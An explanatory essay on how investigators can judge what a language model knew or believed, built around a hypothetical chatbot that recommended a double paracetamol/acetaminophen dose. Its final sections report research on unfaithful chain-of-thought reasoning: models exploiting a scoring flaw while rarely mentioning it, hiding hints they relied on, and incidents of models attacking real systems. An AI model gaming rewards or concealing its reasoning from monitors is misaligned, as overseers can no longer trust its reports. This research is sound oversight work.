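Almost every definition of knowledge is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but a model's luck can be easy to miss. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right about the 600 valid conclusions and wrong about the 600 invalid ones. A test with only valid conclusions would have given it a perfect score. Similarly, a chatbot that says "yes" when an investigator asks whether paracetamol is acetaminophen might also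 say "yes" when asked whether paracetamol is ibuprofen.

Another problem is that a model may have memorised a familiar string of words without being able to do anything else with it. For example, it might complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but give "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Fierro and colleagues use this example to question the common research practice of crediting a model with a fact if it fills in one blank correctly.

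A person can know something they have memorised. Most people learned by rote that seven eights are fifty-six, and they know it because they can use it to work out the price of eight tickets at £7 each. The chatbot's memorised sentence about acetaminophen should count more strongly as knowledge if the chatbot can use it to add up a dose.

It can be hard to tell knowledge of a fact from familiarity with a text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a classical Chinese language model whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 2.39 times higher for made-up historical events than for real ones. The researchers interpreted this as factual knowledge. But the model may have seen many passages about the real events, in which case it would predict similar passages well even if it couldn't answer questions about the events. The model also expressed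 doubt more often on questions it knew than on those it didn't, apparently because expressing doubt is a literary convention in classical texts.

### Why one answer settles little

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. If a chatbot has a 30% chance of naming the right drug each time, an investigator who asks ten times has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of getting only wrong answers. A model choosing blindly from four options, however, will be right a quarter of the time. Turning off the randomness makes the answer repeatable but not more representative, because the software may choose the most likely first token and continue into a wrong answer, even if the model gave a correct answer a higher probability overall.

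A chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question, as the Berlin example shows, and on the rest of the context. A chatbot may know a dose but not give it because the operator has told it never to discuss doses. It may also give the correct dose only because it has just read it in a search result, in which case the answer isn't evidence that the dose is stored in its weights.

### Scoring correct answers against incorrect ones

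In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues propose a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on a single answer. For each question, they list the correct answers, in different wordings, along with plausible incorrect ones, and score every answer using information from the model. The model's knowledge, which they call K, is the fraction of all possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. K is 1 if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and random scores would give about 0.5.

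Here is an invented example for the question "What is another name for paracetamol?" Two of the answers are correct, including APAP, which is an abbreviation of the drug's chemical name. The second column gives the probability that the model will produce each answer. The third gives a probe's score for how likely the answer is to be correct.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
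|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen (correct) | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| APAP (correct) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Ibuprofen | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Aspirin | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Naproxen | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. Ranked by probability, acetaminophen is above aspirin and naproxen but below ibuprofen, and APAP is above only naproxen. Three of the six pairs are ranked correctly, so K is 0.5. Ranked by the probe, acetaminophen is above all three incorrect answers and APAP is above two, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The tester would repeat this with other wordings of the question and average the results.

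The model's most likely single answer here is ibuprofen, which is wrong. An investigator who asked once would probably conclude that the model didn't know, even though the two correct answers together are more likely than ibuprofen.

Gekhman and colleagues call a score "external" if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and "internal" if it can also use the model's intermediate computations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one. In the example, the internal figure is two-thirds higher.

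Researchers tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and used another model to grade them. On average, the internal score was 40% higher than the best external score, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

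For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had never produced it.

The model had information that distinguished those right answers from the wrong ones, but someone had to supply the right answer first. Similarly, people often cannot think of a name but recognise it in a list. If the chatbot could have recognised the danger only after someone pointed it out, it would mislead a court to say that the chatbot knew about the danger, but it would be false to say that it had no information about it.

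### How much of the knowledge is hidden?

Villuri and colleagues tested a probe on the model that always said "yes". The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" gave a score of 0.89, so the model's own outputs contained most of the same information.

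The model was so biased towards "yes" that it scored "yes" above "no" even where its preference for "yes" was weakest. When the researchers moved the cut-off by an amount they had calculated from other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe ranked conclusions only 0.008 better than the outputs did.

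Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model gives useless answers and which look identical from the answers alone. The output probabilities may contain the information but lean too far toward one answer. The information may be detectable in the activations but not in the probabilities, which they call concealed. Or there may be no sign of it anywhere. They found the third situation when they described an ant's moves around a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. On long routes, the outputs scored 0.54 and a probe of the activations only 0.58. On short routes, the probe reached 0.70 and the outputs 0.59, so the activations contained somewhat more information about the answer than the outputs expressed.

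They conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That fits their own logic task but is too strong a conclusion about the work of Gekhman and colleagues, who had compared their probe with rankings based on output probabilities. A badly placed cut-off doesn't change a ranking, so it cannot explain the 40% gap. Another of their results is a bigger problem for research on hidden knowledge. When models wrote free answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes, so some probes may pick up what a correct answer tends to look like. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues also caution in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that many studies of truth in activations relied on unrealistic artificial data.

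It makes sense for an investigator to look at output probabilities before using a probe, because they are easier to obtain and to explain to a court, and they may be enough.

### What training data can show

Training data can settle some cases. Suppose a regulator lowered the maximum dose of a drug in March, and the chatbot's developer had stopped collecting training text the previous December. The weights can't contain the new limit, so the chatbot could have got it only from its context, for instance through a search.

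The published cut-off date isn't always a reliable guide, however. Developers may add newer text in later stages of training. A model's information about a subject can also lag well behind the date, because collections of web pages contain many old copies, as Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues showed in 2024.

Frequency in the training data also matters. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned the people or things involved. An investigator with access to the data could count the documents that mention both paracetamol and acetaminophen, then read a sample to see how many say that they are the same drug, since some might only be price lists that include both names.

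Even thousands of clear statements of a fact in the training data would not prove that the model knew it. A particular statement may not leave a usable trace in the weights, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall even facts that they have stored. The data may also contain contradictory claims, such as that the Earth is round and that it is flat, as Brette points out in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*. If being in the data were enough for knowledge, the model would know both. Slocum and colleagues' experiments show that a model can absorb a false claim if enough training documents repeat it.

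The absence of a fact from the training data also doesn't prove that a model is ignorant of it. A model might never have read that paracetamol is acetaminophen, but could work it out from having read in separate places that each is N-acetyl-para-aminophenol.

Some tools try to link an output to particular training texts. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. If the chatbot ran on one of these models, the tool might find its dosing advice in an old forum post. That would show where the model could have learned the advice, but not that this post caused the answer, since hundreds of other pages might contain the same advice in different words. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, address the causal question by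 estimating how an output would have changed if a training example had been given more or less weight in training. For large models, the calculation takes a lot of computing power and relies on rough approximations.

Outsiders can't use either method on most commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data. An investigator can search public archives of the web, but finding a page there shows only that a developer could have collected it. Researchers have also tried to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. When Michael Duan and colleagues tested several of these techniques on large language models in 2024, most did little better than guessing. In a serious case, the investigator may need the developer's cooperation or a court order to see the training data.

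### Testing the version that people used

An investigator can still test the model directly if there is a baseline to compare the results with. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for example, trained models to hold one secret word without ever stating it, then checked that each had learned the right word. The study collected 1,000 hints in each condition, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 100 how likely each hint was to refer to the word. It repeated the test on a model that hadn't been given this training but had the word in its prompt. Without that comparison, a low score could have meant either that the trained model hadn't learned the word or that it was bad at giving hints.

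For the drug case, a test along these lines could go as follows:

1. Find out from the logs exactly which version of the model answered the user, with which instructions and sampling settings. A product can keep its name while the developer replaces the model behind it.
2. Write down the fact, when it became public and which consequences matter, before asking the model anything. If the fact is newer than all of the training data, the weights can't contain it.
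3. Turn off search and memory and remove the operator's instructions, so that the model has only its weights and the question to work with. Later, repeat the questions with the whole deployed system.
4. Ask in many wordings and many times, perhaps 20 wordings with 50 answers each. Match every yes-or-no question with a similar one that has the opposite answer.
5. Test the consequences. Give the model lists of medicines that use both names, and ask for the total daily dose.
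6. Repeat the questions with the fact stated in the prompt, and then with pairs of drugs that are not the same.
7. If the developer allows access to the output probabilities, calculate K as well.

Suppose that in 940 of 1,000 answers the model correctly says the drugs are the same, and that this rises to 985 when the prompt states the fact. When asked about drugs that are different, it wrongly says they are the same in only 30 of 1,000 answers. The investigator can report that this version had the fact in its weights and could usually recall it. If only 40 answers are correct without the fact in the prompt and 985 with it, the model either lacked the fact or could rarely recall it, and K may help to show which. If the model does badly even when the prompt states the fact, the questions may be unclear, or the model may be unable to use the fact.

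All of this testing has to be done on the version that was in use. If the developer has withdrawn that version but kept the weights, the developer can run it again for the investigation. Testing a newer version is risky because it may have learned the fact since, possibly from news reports about the overdose.

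## Why can a model know a fact under one description and miss it under another?

### One planet with two names

Venus appears after sunset for part of the year and before sunrise for another part. Early Greek astronomers took it for two bodies and called one Hesperus and the other Phosphorus. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege used names like these to ask why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative and "Hesperus is Hesperus" is not, when both sentences only identify a planet with itself. He concluded that a name has both a reference, which is the thing it stands for, and a sense, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes him as calling "the mode of presentation".

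The puzzle is hardest to avoid in reports of what someone believes. Taylor (1998), in *Propositional attitude statements*, uses the Babylonian king Hammurabi as an example. If Hammurabi believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening, did he also believe that Phosphorus often rose in the evening? He might well have denied it.

In most sentences, replacing a name with another name for the same thing doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, and Istanbul is Constantinople, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* states the general rule that from "a = b" and a sentence containing "a", we can infer the same sentence with "b" in its place. The rule seems to fail after "believes that". Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it sounds false that she believes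 that Clark Kent can fly. Philosophers call a context where the swap can make a true sentence false "opaque" or "intensional". "Intensional", with an s, is a different word from "intentional", which means "about something" or "on purpose".

Lois's ignorance of who Superman is explains why she wouldn't draw the conclusion herself, but it doesn't explain why the inference is invalid, because the premises never said that she knew. The rule that lets us swap the names would also imply that she isn't ignorant. Lois realises that Superman is Superman, so swapping one name would give the result that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent. By the same reasoning, an investigator could start from "the chatbot knew that paracetamol is paracetamol" and prove that it knew that paracetamol is acetaminophen, without testing the chatbot.

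### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the problem its best-known form in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). In his example, a man named Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously several times, and thinks that man is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community called Bernard J. Ortcutt, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph would sincerely say that Ortcutt is no spy. But Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat, so it is unclear whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy.

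Quine saw a problem with a plain "no". It respects what Ralph would say, but if we can't replace one name with another for the same man after "believes that", the reports no longer connect Ralph with any actual man, and Ortcutt would surely want to know that someone suspects him. Quine therefore allowed a second kind of report that relates Ralph to Ortcutt himself, such as "Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy." We can use any name for Ortcutt in this kind of report without changing whether it is true.

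Quine called the two kinds of belief notional and relational, but the usual terms now are de dicto and de re. A de dicto report gives a belief as the believer would describe it, while a de re report identifies what the belief is about, however the believer describes it. Ralph believes de dicto that the man in the brown hat is a spy, but not that Ortcutt is. Since Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat, Ralph believes de re, of Ortcutt, that he is a spy. He also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, because Ortcutt is also the man at the beach, and Ralph believes that man is not a spy. Quine pointed out that Ralph isn't contradicting himself, since he doesn't believe of anyone that he both is and isn't a spy.

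Which kind of report is useful depends on the question. The police would need the de dicto report to predict whether Ralph will invite Ortcutt to dinner, and the de re report to work out whose reputation Ralph's gossip has damaged.

A de re report also needs some connection between the believer and the thing. In the late 1960s David Kaplan objected that Ralph can work out that the shortest spy is a spy without suspecting anybody in particular. Similarly, a chatbot that tells everyone not to exceed the limit on the packet has not expressed a belief about paracetamol in particular.

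### The paracetamol case, report by report

In the paracetamol case, the user reported taking 4 g a day under one name and the chatbot recommended another 4 g a day under the other. We assume that the chatbot failed to connect the two names when it gave this advice, and that it has beliefs in whatever sense the investigator accepts.

| The chatbot believed that ... | De dicto | De re |
|---|---|---|
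| the user took 4 g of paracetamol a day | True | True |
| the user took 4 g of acetaminophen a day | False | True |
| it was recommending 4 g of acetaminophen a day | True | True |
| it was recommending 4 g of paracetamol a day | False | True |
| it was recommending the drug that the user already took | False | True |
| the user would take 8 g a day of one drug | False | False |

The last row is false on both readings, for the reason Quine gave about Ralph. The chatbot believed of a drug that the user took 4 g of it, and believed of the same drug that it was itself recommending 4 g. It doesn't follow that the chatbot believed of any drug that the user would take 8 g of it, because it had never added the two amounts.

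A newspaper might report that the chatbot believed an overdose was safe. Read de re, the report is true, because the chatbot believed that the combination it recommended was safe, and that combination was in fact an overdose. Read de dicto, the report would mean that the chatbot thought overdoses were harmless, which is a much more alarming fault, and there is no evidence of it here.

Knowledge reports have the same two readings. Suppose a lawyer argues as follows:

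1. The chatbot knew what the user took, which was 4 g of paracetamol a day.
2. It knew the limit, which is 4 g of paracetamol a day.
3. It knew that it was recommending 4 g of acetaminophen a day.
4. Acetaminophen is paracetamol.
5. Therefore it knew that it was recommending a double dose.

All four premises can be true while the conclusion is false. To reach the conclusion, the lawyer has to replace one drug name with the other after "knew that", and the same kind of substitution fails in the Lois Lane case. The phrase "knew what the user took" makes the substitution easy to miss because it contains neither name.

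Changing the fourth premise to "the chatbot knew that acetaminophen is paracetamol" removes the problem with the names but doesn't make the argument valid. Someone can know several facts without drawing the conclusion that follows from them, as the busy pharmacist did when she handed over both boxes. To support the conclusion, an investigator needs evidence that the chatbot took into account that the two names refer to the same drug when it gave the advice, and that it added the doses. Whether a court would require this evidence is a legal question.

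### Is the report with the swapped name really false?

The table lists "the chatbot believed that the user took 4 g of acetaminophen a day" as false when read de dicto. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* covers the main positions.

Frege would say that the report is false. On his account, a name that comes after "believes that" stands for its usual sense instead of the thing itself. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" then stand for two ways of presenting the same drug, and the chatbot's belief involved only one of them. This fits most people's reaction, but the account has trouble with words like "I" and "this". If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem", his "I" doesn't tell us how Alice thinks of him. Likewise, a nurse who holds up a box and says "the chatbot believed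 that he was taking this" hasn't described how the chatbot represented the drug. Frege's followers have proposed solutions, usually by letting the reporter's way of presenting the thing differ somewhat from the believer's, but it is hard to say how much difference to allow.

Nathan Salmon and others inspired by Bertrand Russell hold that the report is literally true. In their view, the chatbot's belief is about the drug itself, so either name states it correctly. The report misleads because it suggests that the chatbot would have used the word "acetaminophen". Similarly, it is true but misleading to say "John is sober today" about a man who never drinks. Salmon can also explain why Lois Lane is not irrational when she believes both that Superman can fly and that he can't. She believes these things in different ways, and only believing both in the same way would be irrational.

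Critics reply that the swapped report leads people to expect the wrong behaviour. Someone told that the chatbot believed the user was already taking 4 g of acetaminophen would expect it to have warned against taking more, which it didn't. Comparisons are also awkward for Salmon's view. If the chatbot believed that acetaminophen was gentler than paracetamol, then on this view it also believed that acetaminophen was gentler than acetaminophen, and few people would accept that as true, even if misleading.

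Another group thinks that the context of the report matters. Quine pointed out that "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with the painter's other name, "Barbarelli", because "so" refers to whichever name comes before it. Mark Crimmins and John Perry argued in 1989 that belief reports work in a similar way, by referring implicitly to a way of thinking about the thing the belief is about. Mark Richard argued in 1990 that "believes" itself shifts with the context. On his view, a report is true if its words are an acceptable translation of the believer's own representation, by the standards of that conversation.

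On these accounts, the acetaminophen report may be true in one document and false in another. A drug-safety officer who has to enter every case under American names could write it truthfully, because the officer's readers care only about the substance. The same sentence would be false in an inquiry into why the chatbot gave no warning. These accounts face a difficulty when the reporter is confused. An investigator might attribute beliefs to a pharmacy's assistant and an insurer's assistant without realising that both are the same system. If the investigator intends a word to match one way of thinking in the first case and another in the second, the standards conflict and it is unclear which applies.

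Saul Kripke's 1979 puzzle fits the paracetamol case best. Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French, hears good things about a city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a dreary part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating it, and says "London is not pretty", though he hasn't changed his mind about Londres. His French statement, once translated, implies that he believes London is pretty, but his English statement implies that he doesn't.

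"Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are more like "Londres" and "London" than like "Superman" and "Clark Kent", because each is what people in some countries call the drug. A British reader of an American report would translate one as the other. Suppose the chatbot writes in its reasoning that the user takes 4 g of paracetamol, but answers "no" when asked whether the user takes any acetaminophen. If we translate the first statement into American English, the chatbot believes that the user takes acetaminophen, but if we take its answer at face value, it doesn't believe this. Kripke offered no solution. He thought the puzzle exposed a weakness in our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs and that no theory of names was to blame.

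An investigator can't settle this dispute and doesn't need to. Salmon thinks the swapped report is true and Frege thinks it is false, but both would tell the investigator not to write it without an explanation.

### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

A person who learns that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen can usually answer questions that start from either name. Whether an early language model could do the same depended on the order in which the two names appeared in its training text.

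In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but the name from the description 0.0% of the time. In that second case, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description, so there was no sign that it almost had the answer.

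A second experiment showed a similar imbalance with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data. Perhaps the data included far more pages about Tom Cruise than about his mother, which would make the imbalance unsurprising.

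The models could easily reverse a statement if it was in the prompt, so they could recognize that if A is B, then B is A. They failed because learning to produce one name from the other had not taught them the reverse.

How a model is trained affects whether it can recall a fact in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text, against 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. They argued that more training text alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare however much text a developer collects.

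In the drug case, it matters how rarely two names appear together. The fact that paracetamol is acetaminophen must appear on the web thousands of times, in both orders. A regional brand name may appear with its active ingredient only a few times, always in the same order. Recent models still have this problem. In the Oasis example from Calderon and colleagues' 2026 study, a model can say where the band first played but not who first played there.

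Naming a drug's ingredient is a separate task from reading its brand name. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests whether models can read Indian prescriptions, most of which give only a brand. It scores the generic name separately because a model cannot get it from the page and has to know some pharmacology. Drug names can also mislead models. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese drugs when identifying what is in them.

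### Combining two stored facts

Even if the chatbot can go from "acetaminophen" to "paracetamol", it must still connect paracetamol to the user's dose and the dose limit. Researchers call linking two steps like this two-hop reasoning. They have mostly studied it without a written chain of thought, to find out what a model can do before it writes anything down.

The early evidence was hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly by recalling 1984 and then the host of those Games. It could also answer correctly without either fact if "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appeared together often enough in its training data. Yang and colleagues therefore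 left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by teaching models invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o both failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one learned in their original training. Models of that period could therefore combine facts in some cases.

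Larger and newer models still have trouble. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested open models with their reasoning turned off, using questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They first made sure that a model could answer each part separately. For three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, the results were:

| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt | Facts only in the weights |
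|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% correct | 37–64% correct |
| Four or more | Falling steeply, to 29% or less at six | 12% correct or less |

In the prompt version, the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains of facts. The models still combined two facts every time. When the facts were only in their weights, the models failed on at least a third of the questions, although they knew all the facts they needed.

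Smaller models may fail even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results for models with up to 8 billion parameters on a very simple two-step task. The prompt gave three people's birth years in three short sentences, said in three more who was born in the same year as whom, and then asked for a birth year. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. An operator who runs a small model can't assume that putting the right facts in the prompt will be enough.

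The health chatbot's task combined the user's dose, which was in the context, with other facts that were probably in the weights, and none of these experiments tested exactly that combination. With reasoning turned on, the chatbot could write "acetaminophen is paracetamol" and then work from that sentence as if it had been in the prompt, but it might not write it.

### Does a model have modes of presentation?

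For Frege, anyone who knows a language well enough can grasp the sense of its names. Senses are therefore not private mental items, and researchers could not find them in a model's activations. John Perry's distinction between what someone believes and how they believe it is easier to apply. Two internal states might be about the same drug and still lead to different behaviour. If a model has such states, they explain its behaviour in the same way that modes of presentation explain Lois Lane's.

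A person who reads about the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics, and separately about the centre of political change in the French Revolution, connects both descriptions to Paris. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that language models don't reliably form one consistent representation of something that appears in different contexts, and that this is a major cause of the reversal curse.

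Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested a similar idea on a small eight-layer network trained from scratch on facts about arbitrary symbols. While the network was answering a two-hop question, they replaced the activations representing the linking item with activations for the same item taken from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, which suggests that the network represented one item differently in different contexts. Later in training, the network usually still answered correctly after the swap, and it became better at combining facts in new ways at about the same time.

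Despite the shared representation, the network consistently failed when it had learned the second fact but had never used it as the second step of a combination in training. Zhang and colleagues found that its lower layers identified the linking item correctly, but its upper layers had mainly learned to turn a finished answer into output and could not look up the next fact. Sending the activations through the same layers a second time substantially improved the results.

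The chatbot could therefore fail in two ways. It might represent paracetamol and acetaminophen as separate things, as Ralph does with his two men, or it might represent them as one drug and still fail to connect that drug to the dose. Only the first failure resembles Frege's puzzle. An experiment on an eight-layer model with made-up symbols can't show which failure is more common in a commercial model, but there is some evidence that larger models represent the item that links two others. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B puzzles in which an unstated item connected each pair of words, and found signs that the model represented the unstated item first and then the answer.

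Researchers can also look for modes of presentation using only a model's outputs. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) tests whether a model's answers agree when it is asked about the same thing in different words or languages, a method taken from Frege. In the drug case, an investigator could rerun the conversation with "acetaminophen" added to the user's message. If the chatbot then warned of an overdose, the difference in names would be a good explanation for why it gave no warning the first time.

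The investigator should copy the user's way of asking as well as the facts, because models use different drug names depending on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline included the brand name Zoloft. The brand name appeared in 16.5% of these answers when a clinician asked and in 35.3% when someone asked on their own behalf. For aripiprazole, sold as Abilify, the figures were 13.4% and 36.7%. A doctor who tests the chatbot in professional language may therefore never see the pair of names that led to the error.

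### How to word a finding

An investigator who writes that a model knew something should state the description under which the model knew it. The words after "knew that" should be in the model's terms, and the investigator's own descriptions should go elsewhere. For example, "The chatbot knew that it was recommending the drug that the user already took" implies that the chatbot recognized the drug as the one the user had taken. If only the investigator made that connection, the report should instead read "The chatbot recommended acetaminophen, which is the drug that the user already took."

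Frege, Salmon and Kripke could all accept a finding like this one, which uses the invented test results from the previous section: "The user wrote that they took 4 g of paracetamol a day. The chatbot recommended 4 g of acetaminophen a day and did not mention that this was the same drug. When we later asked the same version whether the two names meant the same drug, 940 of its 1,000 answers were yes. We found no evidence that it connected the two names during the conversation."

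Sometimes a name is not specific enough. Kripke also imagined a man who hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and doesn't realise that they are the same person. Two different things can also share a name, as when a fictional target in a security exercise has the same name as a real company. In these cases, the investigator should also record where the model encountered the name and how the surrounding text described it. If the chatbot's reasoning had included the words "acetaminophen, which this user calls paracetamol", the investigator could put both names after "knew that", and would then only have to find out whether the chatbot had added up the doses.

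## How far do a model's own words show what it believed?

Investigators who want to know what a model believed usually start with what it wrote. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' attacks, which it now considers too strong, rested solely on the models' statements about their beliefs. A model's words are still evidence, but their reliability depends on when the model wrote them and for whom.

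Suppose the health chatbot mistook paracetamol and acetaminophen for different drugs. It might have written "different drug, so no conflict" in its chain of thought, then told the user that the two were safe together. When an investigator asked the next day why it gave this advice, it might have replied that it had thought the drugs were different. All three statements point to the same false belief, but they can mislead the investigator for different reasons.

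The chain of thought came before the advice, so hindsight can't have shaped it. It is evidence of what the chatbot believed if the stated belief helped to produce the advice. If the chatbot would have recommended the same dose after writing the opposite, then what it wrote is little evidence of why it recommended that dose. The investigator also needs the original text, because many products show users only a summary of the reasoning.

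A chatbot writes its answers for an audience, so they may not show what it believed. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, and operators add their own instructions. "These are safe together" may therefore only reflect an instruction to be reassuring. To treat that answer as evidence of belief, an investigator needs some reason to think the chatbot would have answered differently if it had taken the names to mean one drug. A model's answer can also differ from the reasoning it wrote beforehand. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in openly available reasoning models, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that the reasoning may be more faithful than the answer.

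When someone asks a chatbot the next day why it gave a piece of advice, its answer can show what it believed at the time only if the answer depends on what happened during the original conversation. Otherwise, it shows only how the chatbot explains such advice when asked.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes the steps that produced the answer. They can't easily observe those steps, so they change something in the prompt or the reasoning and see how that affects the output.

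In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint. For example, the prompt might say that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or the correct answer might appear in metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was added, the hint had presumably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint. On average, Claude's did so in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

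Further training on hard problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

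These models are now old, but the experiment shows why a fact's absence from a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model didn't register it. Even if the chatbot's reasoning never mentioned that acetaminophen is paracetamol, the model might still have registered the fact and been influenced by it.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this with pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers yes again when the rivers are swapped, and gives a different argument each time, at least one of those arguments probably isn't the reason for its answer. Models that reason at length before answering did better on this test but were not entirely faithful.

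Another approach is to alter the reasoning itself. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues truncated and reworded Claude models' chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them. According to the summary in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, which suggests that they did not always need the text. How much they need it varies with the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues found that on easy questions they could often read a model's final answer from its activations well before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard questions, the text was a better guide to the model's progress.

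Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, concludes from evidence of systematic underreporting that watching a model's reasoning is not enough to catch hidden influences. Anthropic, describing how it studied its own incidents, also warns that models don't always put everything they are thinking into words. It cites evaluations in the Claude Mythos 5 system card and work by Betley and colleagues (2026).

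### Why investigators read it anyway

Without writing anything down, a model can easily use a hint that gives away the answer, but it cannot easily plan a long attack on a computer system. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a task is hard enough, current models have to use the chain of thought as working memory, so the reasoning that matters has to appear in text that people can read. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in 2025 by making the hints more complicated. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, it nearly always did so in its chain of thought.

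Incidents tend to be more like the complicated hints. Anthropic says each run in which its models attacked real systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model could hardly keep track of passwords, failed attempts and next steps over that time without writing about them. But it could more easily leave out a single judgement that takes no working out, such as whether the target belonged to a stranger.

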